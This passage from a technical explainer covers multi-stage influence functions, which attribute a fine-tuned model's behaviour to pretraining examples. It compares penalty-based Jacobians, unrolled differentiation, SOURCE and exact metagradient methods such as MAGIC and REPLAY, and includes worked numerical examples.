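The same Jacobian appeared in meta-learning a year before Chen and colleagues' paper. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn starting parameters from which a network adapts quickly to each of many tasks, so they needed the derivative of the adapted parameters with respect to the starting ones. They write it as $(I+H/\lambda)^{-1}$, which equals $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ with $\lambda=\alpha$. They had a similar reason for using a penalty,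 which preserves the dependence on the starting point. Without it, they point out, this dependence shrinks and eventually vanishes as the number of gradient steps grows.

The important difference is that Rajeswaran and colleagues train on the penalized loss, so their Jacobian describes the procedure they use, apart from the error of solving each problem only approximately, which they analyze. They also value the formula's dependence on only the parameters at the end of training, which makes it attractive for influence functions. Anyone with the pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints, and enough of both datasets to estimate the curvatures, can apply it without a record of the optimizer's steps.

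### When fine-tuning adds a new head

If fine-tuning discards the old output layers, the new head has no pretrained values to stay close to. The penalty then covers only the shared layers. Write $W_{pt}$ for their pretrained values, $W$ for their fine-tuned values and $F(W,\Theta)$ for the fine-tuning loss with head $\Theta$. The optimality conditions are

$$F_W(W,\Theta)+\alpha(W-W_{pt})=0,\qquad F_\Theta(W,\Theta)=0.$$

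Differentiating both with respect to the weight $\epsilon$ on a pretraining example gives a joint system for the shared layers and the head:

$$\begin{pmatrix}F_{WW}+\alpha I&F_{W\Theta}\\F_{\Theta W}&F_{\Theta\Theta}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dW/d\epsilon\\d\Theta/d\epsilon\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha\,dW_{pt}/d\epsilon\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the right, $dW_{pt}/d\epsilon$ is the part of the pretraining response that belongs to the shared layers, with the old head adjusting alongside them. The bottom row says that the new head follows $W$ at the rate $-F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}$, exactly as it does on frozen features. Inserting this into the top row yields

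$$\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}=\alpha(S+\alpha I)^{-1}\frac{dW_{pt}}{d\epsilon},\qquad S=F_{WW}-F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}.$$

This is the earlier Jacobian with $S$ in place of $H_{ft}$. The matrix $S$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along $W$ when the head can readjust, and it is never larger than $F_{WW}$ in any direction if $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ is positive definite. With $F_{WW}=2$, $F_{W\Theta}=F_{\Theta\Theta}=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $S$ is 1 and about 9% of a pretraining shift in $W$ remains after fine-tuning. Holding the head fixed would give about 5%.

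Bao and colleagues leave the output layer, or head, out of the calculation, partly because its size may differ between the two models. In the block system, this amounts to holding the head fixed. This removes the need for the mixed derivatives, but it overstates the curvature and omits the part of the query's response that runs through the head.

As $\alpha$ grows, $dW/d\epsilon$ approaches $dW_{pt}/d\epsilon$, and the system reduces to Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1. Freezing the shared layers therefore corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty.

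### The Jacobian as a filter

The Hessian $H_{ft}$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular axes, each with its own curvature $h$. Along such an axis, $J$ simply multiplies a shift in the pretrained parameters by

$$\frac{\alpha}{h+\alpha}.$$

Half of the shift survives where the curvature equals $\alpha$. The table shows the surviving fraction for three curvatures.

| Curvature $h$ | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ |
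|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Where curvature is high, the fine-tuning data tightly constrain the parameters, so fine-tuning overwrites most of what pretraining left in that direction. In a nearly flat direction, fine-tuning changes the parameters little, so almost all of the pretraining shift remains.

The filter can reorder the pretraining examples. Suppose one example shifts the pretrained parameters by 1 along the axis with curvature 5, and a second shifts them by 0.1 along the axis with curvature 0.01. The query is equally sensitive to both axes. With $\alpha=0.1$, the shifts that survive fine-tuning are about 0.02 and 0.09, so the second example matters more, even though its original shift was ten times smaller. With $\alpha=1$, they are about 0.17 and 0.10, so the first example matters more. The order switches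 at $\alpha\approx0.54$. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects which examples a developer would look at, as well as the size of their scores.

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the factor goes to zero in every direction with positive curvature but stays at 1 in exactly flat directions. In the limit, $J$ therefore keeps only the part of a shift that lies along flat directions. If every curvature is positive, no part of the shift remains, and the convexity obstacle returns.

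This limit is exactly right for a linear model with fixed features and more parameters than fine-tuning examples, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss until it fits the data. The gradient has no component along flat directions, so the model keeps its starting values there, while the data determine everything else. *Train on Validation (ToV)* suggests that it is reasonable to approximate fine-tuning by such a model, with the gradients of the pretrained network as its features. If so, a very small $\alpha$ has some justification even without a penalty in training. But those features also depend on $\theta_{pt}$, and the filter ignores how removing a pretraining example changes them.

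At the other extreme, a very large $\alpha$ makes $J$ approximately the identity matrix, so any shift in the pretrained parameters carries over almost unchanged to the fine-tuned parameters. First-order MAML, a variant of meta-learning that needs less compute, uses this approximation. It is reasonable for a short fine-tuning run with small steps, but it is an odd description of the penalized problem, because such a strong penalty would leave $\theta_{ft}$ hardly different from $\theta_{pt}$.

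The filter fails in directions of negative curvature. With $\alpha=0.1$, a direction with curvature $-0.09$ gets a factor of 10, and one with curvature $-0.11$ gets $-10$, so a tiny error in the estimated curvature could reverse the sign of a score. For the usual losses, replacing $H_{ft}$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this by keeping every factor between 0 and 1. The replacement also rules out, by construction, that fine-tuning amplifies a difference inherited from pretraining.

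The amount of fine-tuning data affects the filter only indirectly. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of steps in an image test, the average absolute score fell from 0.22 to 0.15. They conclude that pretraining matters less when there is more fine-tuning data, which is plausible. However, $L_{ft}$ is an average over the $M$ examples, so adding similar examples doesn't systematically raise its curvature, and the number of steps does not appear in $J$. With $\alpha$ held fixed, the drop must have come from changes in the final parameters and in the gradients and curvature at those parameters.

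Under a Bayesian interpretation, $\alpha$ would depend on $M$. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and we treat the pretrained parameters as the center of a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$, then $\alpha=1/(M\sigma^2)$. Tripling the data would cut $\alpha$ to a third, and more of the pretraining influence would disappear in every direction with positive curvature.

### Differences between the published formulas

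Chen and colleagues write the penalty as $\alpha\|W-W_{pt}\|^2$, without the factor of one half. Its second derivative is $2\alpha$, so their formula contains $2\alpha$ wherever the one above has $\alpha$. Their experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which corresponds to 0.02 in the notation above.

Bao and colleagues use $\frac{\alpha}{2}$ in their main text. Their appendix starts without the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$, adds it two equations later, and still has $2\alpha$ in an intermediate result before reaching $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$. The final expression is correct for the penalty with the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$.

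They define the score as the derivative of the query's measurement with respect to $\epsilon$, so their formula should have a leading minus sign. In the appendix, the minus sign is present in the expression for the pretraining response but disappears when they substitute this into the fine-tuning response. Someone who took their definition literally would get helpful and harmful examples the wrong way around.

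The same proof makes a more serious mistake when it sets $\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft})$ to zero because $\theta_{ft}$ supposedly minimizes the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The derivation treats $\theta_{ft}$ as the minimum of the penalized loss, where the condition is $\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft})+\alpha(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{pt})=0$. Both conditions can hold only if $\theta_{ft}=\theta_{pt}$, meaning fine-tuning did not change the parameters. The final formula is still correct because the derivative requires only that the two terms keep canceling, not that each is zero.

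A different penalty can also allow for a zero gradient of $L_{ft}$ at $\theta_{ft}$. Suppose the penalty pulls toward the current $\theta_{ft}$ instead of $\theta_{pt}$, and this target shifts by the same amount as the pretrained parameters whenever they move. If $\theta_{ft}$ minimizes $L_{ft}$, it then also minimizes the penalized loss, and differentiating gives the same $J$. This version fits a converged model better, but it is even more obviously artificial because it assumes outright that the starting point pulls on the final parameters.

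### Comparing pretraining and fine-tuning examples

Bao and colleagues drop the $\alpha$ in front of the inverse, on the grounds that only the relative order of the scores matters to them. For their purpose this is harmless. At a fixed $\alpha$, the missing factor is the same positive number for every pretraining example, so the ranking stays the same. (The $\alpha$ inside the inverse must stay, because it affects different directions differently.)

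The factor matters for a question that developers of a faulty model are likely to ask, which is whether an error comes from the pretraining data or from the fine-tuning data. To answer it we need the effects of both kinds of example on one scale. Under the penalized loss, removing a fine-tuning example $x$ changes the final parameters by approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_{ft}(x,\theta_{ft}),$$

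where $\ell_{ft}$ is the fine-tuning loss on one example. Removing a pretraining example $z$ changes them by approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

In one dimension, with equal gradients, the term containing $H_{ft}$ cancels, and the pretraining effect divided by the fine-tuning effect is

$$\frac{\alpha M}{N h_{pt}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $M=10$, $N=100$ and pretraining curvature $h_{pt}=1$, the ratio is 0.01, so deleting the pretraining example has a hundredth of the effect of deleting the fine-tuning example.

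Without the outer $\alpha$, the ratio would be 0.1, which is ten times too large. At $\alpha=10^{-4}$, it would be 10,000 times too large. If we drop $\alpha$ and also ignore the different dataset sizes, by comparing scores per unit of weight instead of per removed example, the ratio here is exactly 1 and the two examples look equally important.

Dropping the factor also hides the convexity obstacle. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the true score in any curved direction goes to zero, but $(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ alone approaches an ordinary inverse and produces scores of normal size. These scores still rank the pretraining examples even if all their effects are negligible, so a list of the most influential examples is not enough to show that pretraining mattered for the query.

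Restoring $\alpha$ makes the comparison consistent, but the result may still be unreliable, because the ratio is proportional to $\alpha$ and no one has measured $\alpha$. The ratio is just as sensitive to $h_{pt}$. If $h_{pt}$ were 0.001, the ratio would be 10 instead of 0.01, and the pretraining example would matter more. In the flattest directions of a large network, the value used for $h_{pt}$ is mostly the damping constant added to make the pretraining Hessian invertible. The conclusion about which dataset was responsible could therefore depend largely on $\alpha$ and the damping constant, which are both arbitrary.

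### Does fine-tuning behave like the penalized problem?

Most fine-tuning runs have no proximity penalty. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds the same penalty to study how networks change, and notes that conventional fine-tuning corresponds to a penalty strength of zero. The paper argues that ordinary training already encourages the parameters to stay close to their starting values, but acknowledges that the distance can be substantial.

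Their theory shows what an explicit penalty contributes. For a squared loss and a sufficiently smooth network, they bound the distance from the pretrained parameters after training time $t$ by

$$C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $C$ depends on the network's smoothness and its initial error. (They sum the loss over the examples where this account averages it, so their $\lambda$ plays the part of $M\alpha$.) With $\lambda=1$ the bound never exceeds $C$, however long training lasts. Without a penalty it is $Ct$, which keeps growing. For short runs the two bounds are nearly the same, which gives some support to the idea that early stopping can stand in for a penalty. These are upper limits on distance, however, and two procedures that obey the same limit can respond quite differently to a shift in the starting point.

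The Jacobian $J$ derived above may not apply even when training uses a proximity penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues modify the usual update so that the penalty acts only when moving away from the pretrained parameters would raise the fine-tuning loss. At the penalized minimum, moving further away would still lower that loss, so the modified rule would switch the penalty off and continue past this point. $J$ describes the solution of the penalized problem, so it would not describe the result of this rule.

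#### The choice of $\alpha$

In the notation used here, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 for a small image network. Bao and colleagues set it to at most $10^{-4}$ for language models and merge it into the damping constant of the fine-tuning curvature. The two values needn't agree because the models differ so much, but the gap shows how much freedom there is in choosing $\alpha$. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the first value lets about two thirds of a pretraining shift through, and the second at most about 1%.

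In principle the optimality condition offers a way to estimate $\alpha$. If the penalized problem described the fine-tuned model exactly, then

$$\nabla L_{ft}(\theta_{ft})=\alpha(\theta_{pt}-\theta_{ft}).$$

If the penalty described the fine-tuning correctly, the average fine-tuning gradient at the final checkpoint would point directly toward the pretrained parameters, and its length divided by the distance between the checkpoints would be $\alpha$. If the gradient pointed in any other direction, no value of $\alpha$ would fit. For a fully converged model, the gradient is zero and the estimate would be $\alpha=0$, which brings back the convexity obstacle unless there are flat directions.

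#### What the distance between checkpoints can show

Bao and colleagues test their premise differently, by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the parameters. They compare BLOOM-560m with BLOOMZ-560m, a version fine-tuned on many tasks, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In both pairs, fine-tuning moved the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers by at most 8% of their pretrained norm (overall length).

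| Model pair | Squared distance | Added loss at $\alpha=10^{-4}$ | Final fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m and BLOOMZ-560m | 368.7 | 0.0184 | 1.6132 |
| Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b | 94.5 | 0.0047 | 0.8209 |

The added losses are about 1% and 0.6% of the final fine-tuning losses, and Bao and colleagues call them negligible. They are small mainly because $\alpha$ is small. Each is $\frac{\alpha}{2}$ times the squared distance, so with $\alpha=0.1$ they would be about 18 and 4.7, far more than the loss of either model. The measurement shows that a very weak penalty would have added little to these models' losses, but not that fine-tuning proceeded as if the penalty were there.

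A small distance between $\theta_{pt}$ and $\theta_{ft}$ also doesn't show that the derivative is right. The distance measures how far fine-tuning moved the model, while $J$ is how much the endpoint would change if the starting point changed. Suppose $\theta_{pt}=1$ and $\theta_{ft}=1.05$, a distance of 5%. If fine-tuning adds 0.05 to any nearby starting value, then $J=1$ and a small shift in the pretrained parameter carries over in full. If instead the fine-tuning loss has its only minimum at 1.05 and training reaches it, then $J=0$. The two checkpoints are the same in both cases, so the distance between them can't determine $J$.

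A direct test would change $\theta_{pt}$ slightly, repeat only the fine-tuning run with the same data order and random seed, and compare the resulting shift with the one $J$ predicts. This takes much less compute than pretraining again. It would also separate errors in $J$ from errors in the pretraining half of the score, unlike the correlation of 0.40 with retraining that Chen and colleagues report. Another option is to compute the Jacobian of the finite fine-tuning run by differentiating through its steps.

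#### Whether Euclidean distance is the right measure

Even if fine-tuning preserves something of its starting point, Euclidean distance may be the wrong way to describe what it preserves. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact description for diagonal linear networks. These are toy models that predict a weighted sum of input features, where each feature's coefficient comes from multiplying weights in two layers. The network learns a pretraining task and then a fine-tuning task, each to zero training error.

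Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data equally well, so the question is which of them training selects. Anguita and colleagues prove that it selects the one with the lowest total penalty, where each feature has its own penalty on the size of its coefficient. Pretraining enters only through these penalties: under some initializations, a feature that was important in pretraining is cheaper to use in fine-tuning. Depending on the scale of the initial weights in each layer, the total approaches one of three forms in the limit. One is the sum of the absolute coefficients and another is their ordinary Euclidean norm, and neither of these depends on pretraining at all. The remaining form is

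$$\sum_i\frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_{pt,i}|},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the fine-tuned coefficient of feature $i$ and $\beta_{pt,i}$ the pretrained one. None of the three measures the distance from the pretrained coefficients.

The difference affects the derivative. Suppose there are two features, the pretrained coefficients are 3 and 1, and any new coefficients that add up to 1 fit the fine-tuning data. Minimizing the weighted sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. A vanishing Euclidean penalty instead selects the point closest to the pretrained coefficients, which is 1.5 and $-0.5$. If pretraining raises its first coefficient slightly, the first fine-tuned coefficient rises at a rate of 0.0625 under the weighted sum and 0.5 under the Euclidean rule. The rates can also differ in sign. If the first pretrained coefficient were $-3$, raising it toward zero would increase the weighted sum's penalty on that feature,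 so the rate would be $-0.0625$ under the weighted sum but still $+0.5$ under the Euclidean rule.

The sign reversal partly reflects a choice in the theory. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues rebalance the weights so that the network starts by predicting zero for every input. This erases the signs of the pretrained coefficients. They note that without this step, fine-tuning would favor coefficients with the same sign as before. The example also applies the Euclidean rule to the coefficients, whereas the multi-stage formula applies it to the underlying weights. So the theory doesn't determine the correct $J$ for a language model, but it shows that the influence of pretraining on fine-tuning can depend on the scale of the initial weights in different layers, which a single constant $\alpha$ cannot represent. In experiments with a ResNet, an image network pretrained on 98 classes and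 fine-tuned on two others, changing those scales affected how well the fine-tuned network generalized.

A more flexible penalty is possible. Rajeswaran and colleagues mention that its strength could be a vector or a full matrix instead of a single number. With the penalty $\frac12(\theta-\theta_{pt})^\top A(\theta-\theta_{pt})$ and a fixed positive definite matrix $A$, the same derivation gives

$$J=(H_{ft}+A)^{-1}A.$$

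One natural choice is to measure distance by how much a move away from $\theta_{pt}$ raises the pretraining loss. Near the pretrained minimum this means $A=cH_{pt}$ for some constant $c$. The pretraining Hessian then cancels against its inverse in the score, which becomes

$$I(z,x_t)=-c\,\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top(H_{ft}+cH_{pt})^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

This is the single-stage influence for one model trained on both datasets at once, with weight $c$ on the pretraining loss, except that we evaluate the pretraining terms at a different point. The pooled approach ignores that fine-tuning came second, but it follows from the two-stage derivation if we measure distance differently. How much the order of the stages matters therefore depends on the penalty we assume, and we cannot tell from either checkpoint which penalty, if any, comes closest to what the optimizer did.

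## Following the fine-tuning run step by step from its starting point

Fine-tuning is a finite sequence of updates, and each update is a differentiable function of the parameters before it. The final parameters are therefore already a function of $\theta_{pt}$, and one can differentiate through the whole sequence without adding a penalty. This technique is called unrolled differentiation. For gradient descent, let $\theta_0=\theta_{pt}$, let $L_t$ be the loss on the batch at step $t$, and let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate:

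$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L_t(\theta_t).$$

If $\theta_t$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by $H_t\delta$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $\theta_t$. The next parameters therefore shift by $(I-\eta_tH_t)\delta$. Over all $T$ steps, these matrices multiply:

$$J=(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_1H_1)(I-\eta_0H_0).$$

The first step is on the right because it acts on the shift first. This calculation doesn't require the run to have converged. If fine-tuning adds a new head, the head's random starting values don't depend on pretraining, so the initial shift is zero in the head's entries. Later steps pass some of the shift on to the head.

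We can check this method on the one-parameter model from the penalty section. In that model $\theta_{pt}=1$, and extra weight on the point $z=3$ moves it at rate $+2$. The fine-tuning loss is $0.2(\theta-2)^2$. Twenty steps with learning rate 0.1 end at $\theta_{ft}\approx1.56$, with $J=0.96^{20}\approx0.44$. For the query loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ the score is about 0.49, which predicts that removing the point changes the query loss by $-0.00493$. Retraining both stages without the point gives $-0.00494$. After 200 steps $J$ is only about 0.0003, so $\theta_{ft}$ barely depends on $\theta_{pt}$, which is nearly the convexity obstacle again.

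To compute a score, one never has to form $J$ itself. Start with the query gradient $u_T=\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})$ and work backward through the run:

$$u_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,u_{t+1}.$$

Each step requires one Hessian-vector product, and the final result is $u_0=J^\top\nabla m$. The multi-stage score is $-u_0^\top H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt})$, which is the single-stage score with $u_0$ in place of the query gradient.

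The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For a model with three billion parameters at two bytes each, storing 1,000 steps takes 6 terabytes. Working forward avoids this storage. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) explains that forward-mode differentiation has little memory overhead but handles one input at a time. Here, one forward pass would follow the shift from a single pretraining example, so ranking millions of examples would take millions of passes, whereas one backward pass covers all examples for one query.

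### How much of a shift survives

On a quadratic loss with a constant learning rate $\eta$, a change in the starting point along a direction with curvature $h$ shrinks to a fraction $(1-\eta h)^T$ of its original size after $T$ steps. The table compares this fraction with the penalty's factor $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ for $\eta=0.1$, $T=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

| Curvature $h$ | 100 gradient steps | Penalty with $\alpha=0.1$ |
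|---|---|---|
| 5 | about $10^{-30}$ | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| $-0.09$ | 2.4 | 10 |

Setting $\alpha=1/(\eta T)$ gives the rough match. With $x=\eta Th$, the penalty's factor becomes $1/(1+x)$, and $(1-\eta h)^T$ is close to $e^{-x}$ for small steps. Both are close to $1-x$ when $x$ is small, so they agree in flat directions. At positive curvature the penalty's factor is always larger, and the absolute gap is widest, about 0.2, where the curvature is 2.5 times $\alpha$.

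The relative mismatch is largest in steep directions, where the penalty keeps 2% of a shift that the actual run would erase. This can matter because query gradients are often larger in steep directions. If the query gradient were 100 times larger along the axis with curvature 5 than along the axis with curvature 0.01, that spurious 2% would outweigh the flat axis's entire contribution. Between curvatures of $-0.09$ and $-0.11$, where the penalty's factor flips sign, the factor for 100 gradient steps only rises from 2.4 to 3.0.

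If the learning rate follows a schedule, the sum of the learning rates replaces $\eta T$. If the rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over the 100 steps, the sum is about 5. The matching $\alpha$ then doubles to 0.2, and a direction with curvature 0.1 keeps about 60% instead of 37%.

With momentum, each update also depends on a velocity, a running sum of past gradients. One then has to follow shifts in the parameters and in the velocity together. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give the matrix for one step with momentum $\mu$ and weight decay $\kappa$ (a pull of the weights toward zero):

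$$\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_t(H_t+\kappa I)&-\eta_t\mu I\\ H_t+\kappa I&\mu I\end{pmatrix}.$$

If fine-tuning starts with zero velocity, $J$ is the upper left block of the product of these matrices. Weight decay acts like extra curvature in every direction. Momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient count about ten times in total, so the matching $\alpha$ is $(1-\mu)/(\eta T)=0.01$. The direction with curvature 0.01 then keeps 37% of a shift, compared with 90% without momentum.

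Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size. If those estimates stay roughly constant at values $s_i$, the matching penalty has a separate strength $s_i/(\eta T)$ for each parameter. This is the matrix penalty $A$ from the previous section, with $J\approx(H_{ft}+A)^{-1}A$. For example, if a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over a billion parameters, each entry is about $3\times10^{-5}$. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, the strength is about $3\times10^{-4}$. That is not far from the $10^{-4}$ or less that Bao and colleagues used, although in a real model the values would vary a lot between parameters. This approximation leaves out how the $s_i$ depend on the starting point, which exact differentiation through Adam must include.

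### SOURCE: segments instead of steps

Storing a whole pretraining run is even harder, so SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) replaces individual steps with averages over long segments. It starts from the exact derivative, which sums the effects of every use of the example $z$. Each time the optimizer uses $z$, it moves the parameters along $z$'s gradient, and every later step multiplies this movement by its own $I-\eta H$.

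Next they divide the run into segments and treat the gradients and Hessians within each one as random draws with a fixed mean. They also treat draws at different steps as independent. For a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, mean Hessian $\bar H$ and mean gradient $\bar g(z)$, the uses of $z$ add up to a geometric series. In the notation used here, the response of the parameters at the end of the segment is

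$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\approx-\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g(z).$$

In a direction with high curvature $h$, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by about $1/h$, as an ordinary influence function does. In a flat direction, the factor levels off at $\bar\eta K$, because a finite run can move the parameters only a limited distance. With curvature 0.001 and $\bar\eta K=100$, an undamped influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000, and SOURCE multiplies it by about 95.

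Bae and colleagues point out that this factor behaves much like $1/(h+\lambda)$ with damping $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$, so the damping constant can be derived from the run instead of tuned by hand. The same approximation links $\alpha$ to the length of fine-tuning. The surviving fraction $e^{-\bar\eta Kh}$ equals one minus $h$ times the segment's factor, and replacing that factor with $1/(h+\lambda)$ makes the fraction $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$.

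A later segment acts on an inherited shift through $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$. With one segment for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, the score is therefore

$$I(z,x_t)\approx-\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft})^\top e^{-\eta_{ft}T_{ft}\bar H_{ft}}\big(I-e^{-\eta_{pt}T_{pt}\bar H_{pt}}\big)\bar H_{pt}^{-1}\,\bar g(z).$$

SOURCE doesn't require either run to converge, and it needs no constants beyond the training settings. It averages curvature and gradients over a few saved checkpoints, six in the standard experiments. It represents curvature with EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation whose eigenvalues are easy to compute, so it only has to apply the exponential to those eigenvalues. This takes the compute of a single-stage influence function with the same approximation, multiplied by the number of checkpoints. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces the multiplier to the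 number of segments.

SOURCE estimates an average over possible batch orders, so it doesn't require the step at which the optimizer used $z$. For the same reason, its score can't distinguish an early use from a late one within a segment. The independence assumption is another weakness, since consecutive points on a training path resemble each other. Using more segments allows for changes in curvature during the run but requires more computation.

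A single segment gives the classical formula if it is long enough. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves a related result for stochastic gradient descent. Unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions under conditions that include bounded iterates and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Those learning rates suit a stage whose own examples we want to score, but in a later stage an infinite sum would drive $J$ to zero in every direction of positive curvature.

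Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on two-stage training, and it outperformed methods that pool the two datasets. In one test, a network learned digits at four rotation angles and then continued training on digits at a fifth. Both stages were the same kind of classification task, so the change between them was much milder than going from next-word prediction to a new task.

### Implicit differentiation for pretraining, backpropagation for fine-tuning

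The two stages don't need the same treatment. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, use the implicit function theorem for the long pretraining run and differentiate through the shorter fine-tuning run step by step. Their purpose is to tune pretraining hyperparameters $\phi$, such as the weight of each task in a multitask loss, so that the model does better after fine-tuning. The derivative they need is

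$$\frac{dm}{d\phi}=-\nabla m^\top\,J\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L_{pt}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

To keep $J$ from vanishing, they stop fine-tuning after $K$ steps, before it converges, and backpropagate through those steps instead of adding a proximity penalty. Their algorithm trains for a while on the pretraining loss, copies the result, takes the $K$ steps on the copy, computes the derivative and adjusts $\phi$. It then resumes pretraining where it left off. In two applications, this improved AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives, by up to 3.9% on protein-interaction graphs and up to 1.9% on heart recordings.

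To turn this into a multi-stage influence function, let $\phi_i$ be the weight of pretraining example $z_i$, so that $L_{pt}=\frac1N\sum_i\phi_i\ell_{pt}(z_i,\theta)$. The mixed derivative is then $\frac1N\nabla\ell_{pt}(z_i,\theta)$, and the formula becomes the multi-stage score divided by $N$. Even with millions of weights, the backward pass through fine-tuning and the inverse-Hessian-vector product are the same for all of them, so each additional example needs only its own gradient.

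Attribution needs a more accurate derivative than hyperparameter tuning does. Someone tuning hyperparameters takes a small step, trains further and computes a new derivative, so a roughly correct direction may be good enough. An influence score has to predict the effect of removing an example from a single derivative. The truncation to $K$ steps also matters more for attribution. With a learning rate of 0.1, a shift in the starting point along a direction of curvature 0.1 shrinks to 90% of its size after 10 steps and 37% after 100. If the real run had 100 steps, a score that differentiates through only 10 of them would overstate what pretraining contributed in that direction. For attribution, $K$ should therefore be the length of the actual run.

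Raghu and colleagues also approximate the inverse Hessian, using a truncated Neumann series, which sums terms of the form $(I-aH)^j$ for a small step size $a$. After $n$ terms, multiplying the sum by $a$ gives $(I-(I-aH)^n)H^{-1}$. This is exactly the response after $n$ gradient steps of size $a$ on a quadratic loss.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, treat the damping from early truncation as undesirable because it most affects flat directions, which they find are essential to good scores. The unrolled view suggests an exception when $an$ equals the sum of the learning rates in the real pretraining run, because the truncated series then has about the damping that the run would imply.

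### Exact differentiation through training

With enough computation, exact unrolling can follow the training path without approximation. It had previously been limited to tiny networks, and Bae and colleagues knew of no case larger than 300,000 parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied it to Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They give every training example a weight and compute the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to all those weights, including the weights' effect through the optimizer's internal averages.

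For gradient descent, this is again the backward recursion for $u_t$. If example $x_i$ is in the batch at step $t$, that step adds $-\eta_t\,u_{t+1}^\top\nabla\ell(x_i,\theta_t)$ to the example's score, up to the scaling of the batch loss.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves the memory problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. Training is deterministic once every random choice is fixed, so any state can be recomputed from an earlier saved one. REPLAY saves only the starts of long segments, then goes through those segments in reverse order, dividing each into shorter ones. For a run of 1,000 steps split ten ways at each level, it would hold about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000. It would need about three forward passes over the run in total, plus the backward differentiation. A replay therefore takes a few times as much compute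 as training, and each query needs its own replay.

The predictions can be very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same random choices, including the starting weights and batch order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B on instruction-tuning data. Existing methods reached 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. Keeping the random choices fixed makes the task easier in one respect, because it removes noise that affects influence functions meant to predict the average over many runs.

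Developers can share replays across many queries. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, arrange the scores in a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of rows. With $B$ replays, they compute $B$ such sums, then estimate each row by projecting it onto the space those sums span. The projection needs one extra forward-mode pass per replay.

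They choose the sums by two methods, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to reproduce the matrix as a whole, so queries with large scores dominate. SPELL gives every query equal weight, which suits predicting the results of retraining. The linear datamodeling score measures how good those predictions are. It is the rank correlation between the outcomes predicted by summing scores and the actual outcomes of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

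For 500 queries on a 92-million-parameter language model, SPELL scored 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 for exact scores from 500 replays. Sharing replays makes the scores much less accurate, and it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a single wrong answer.

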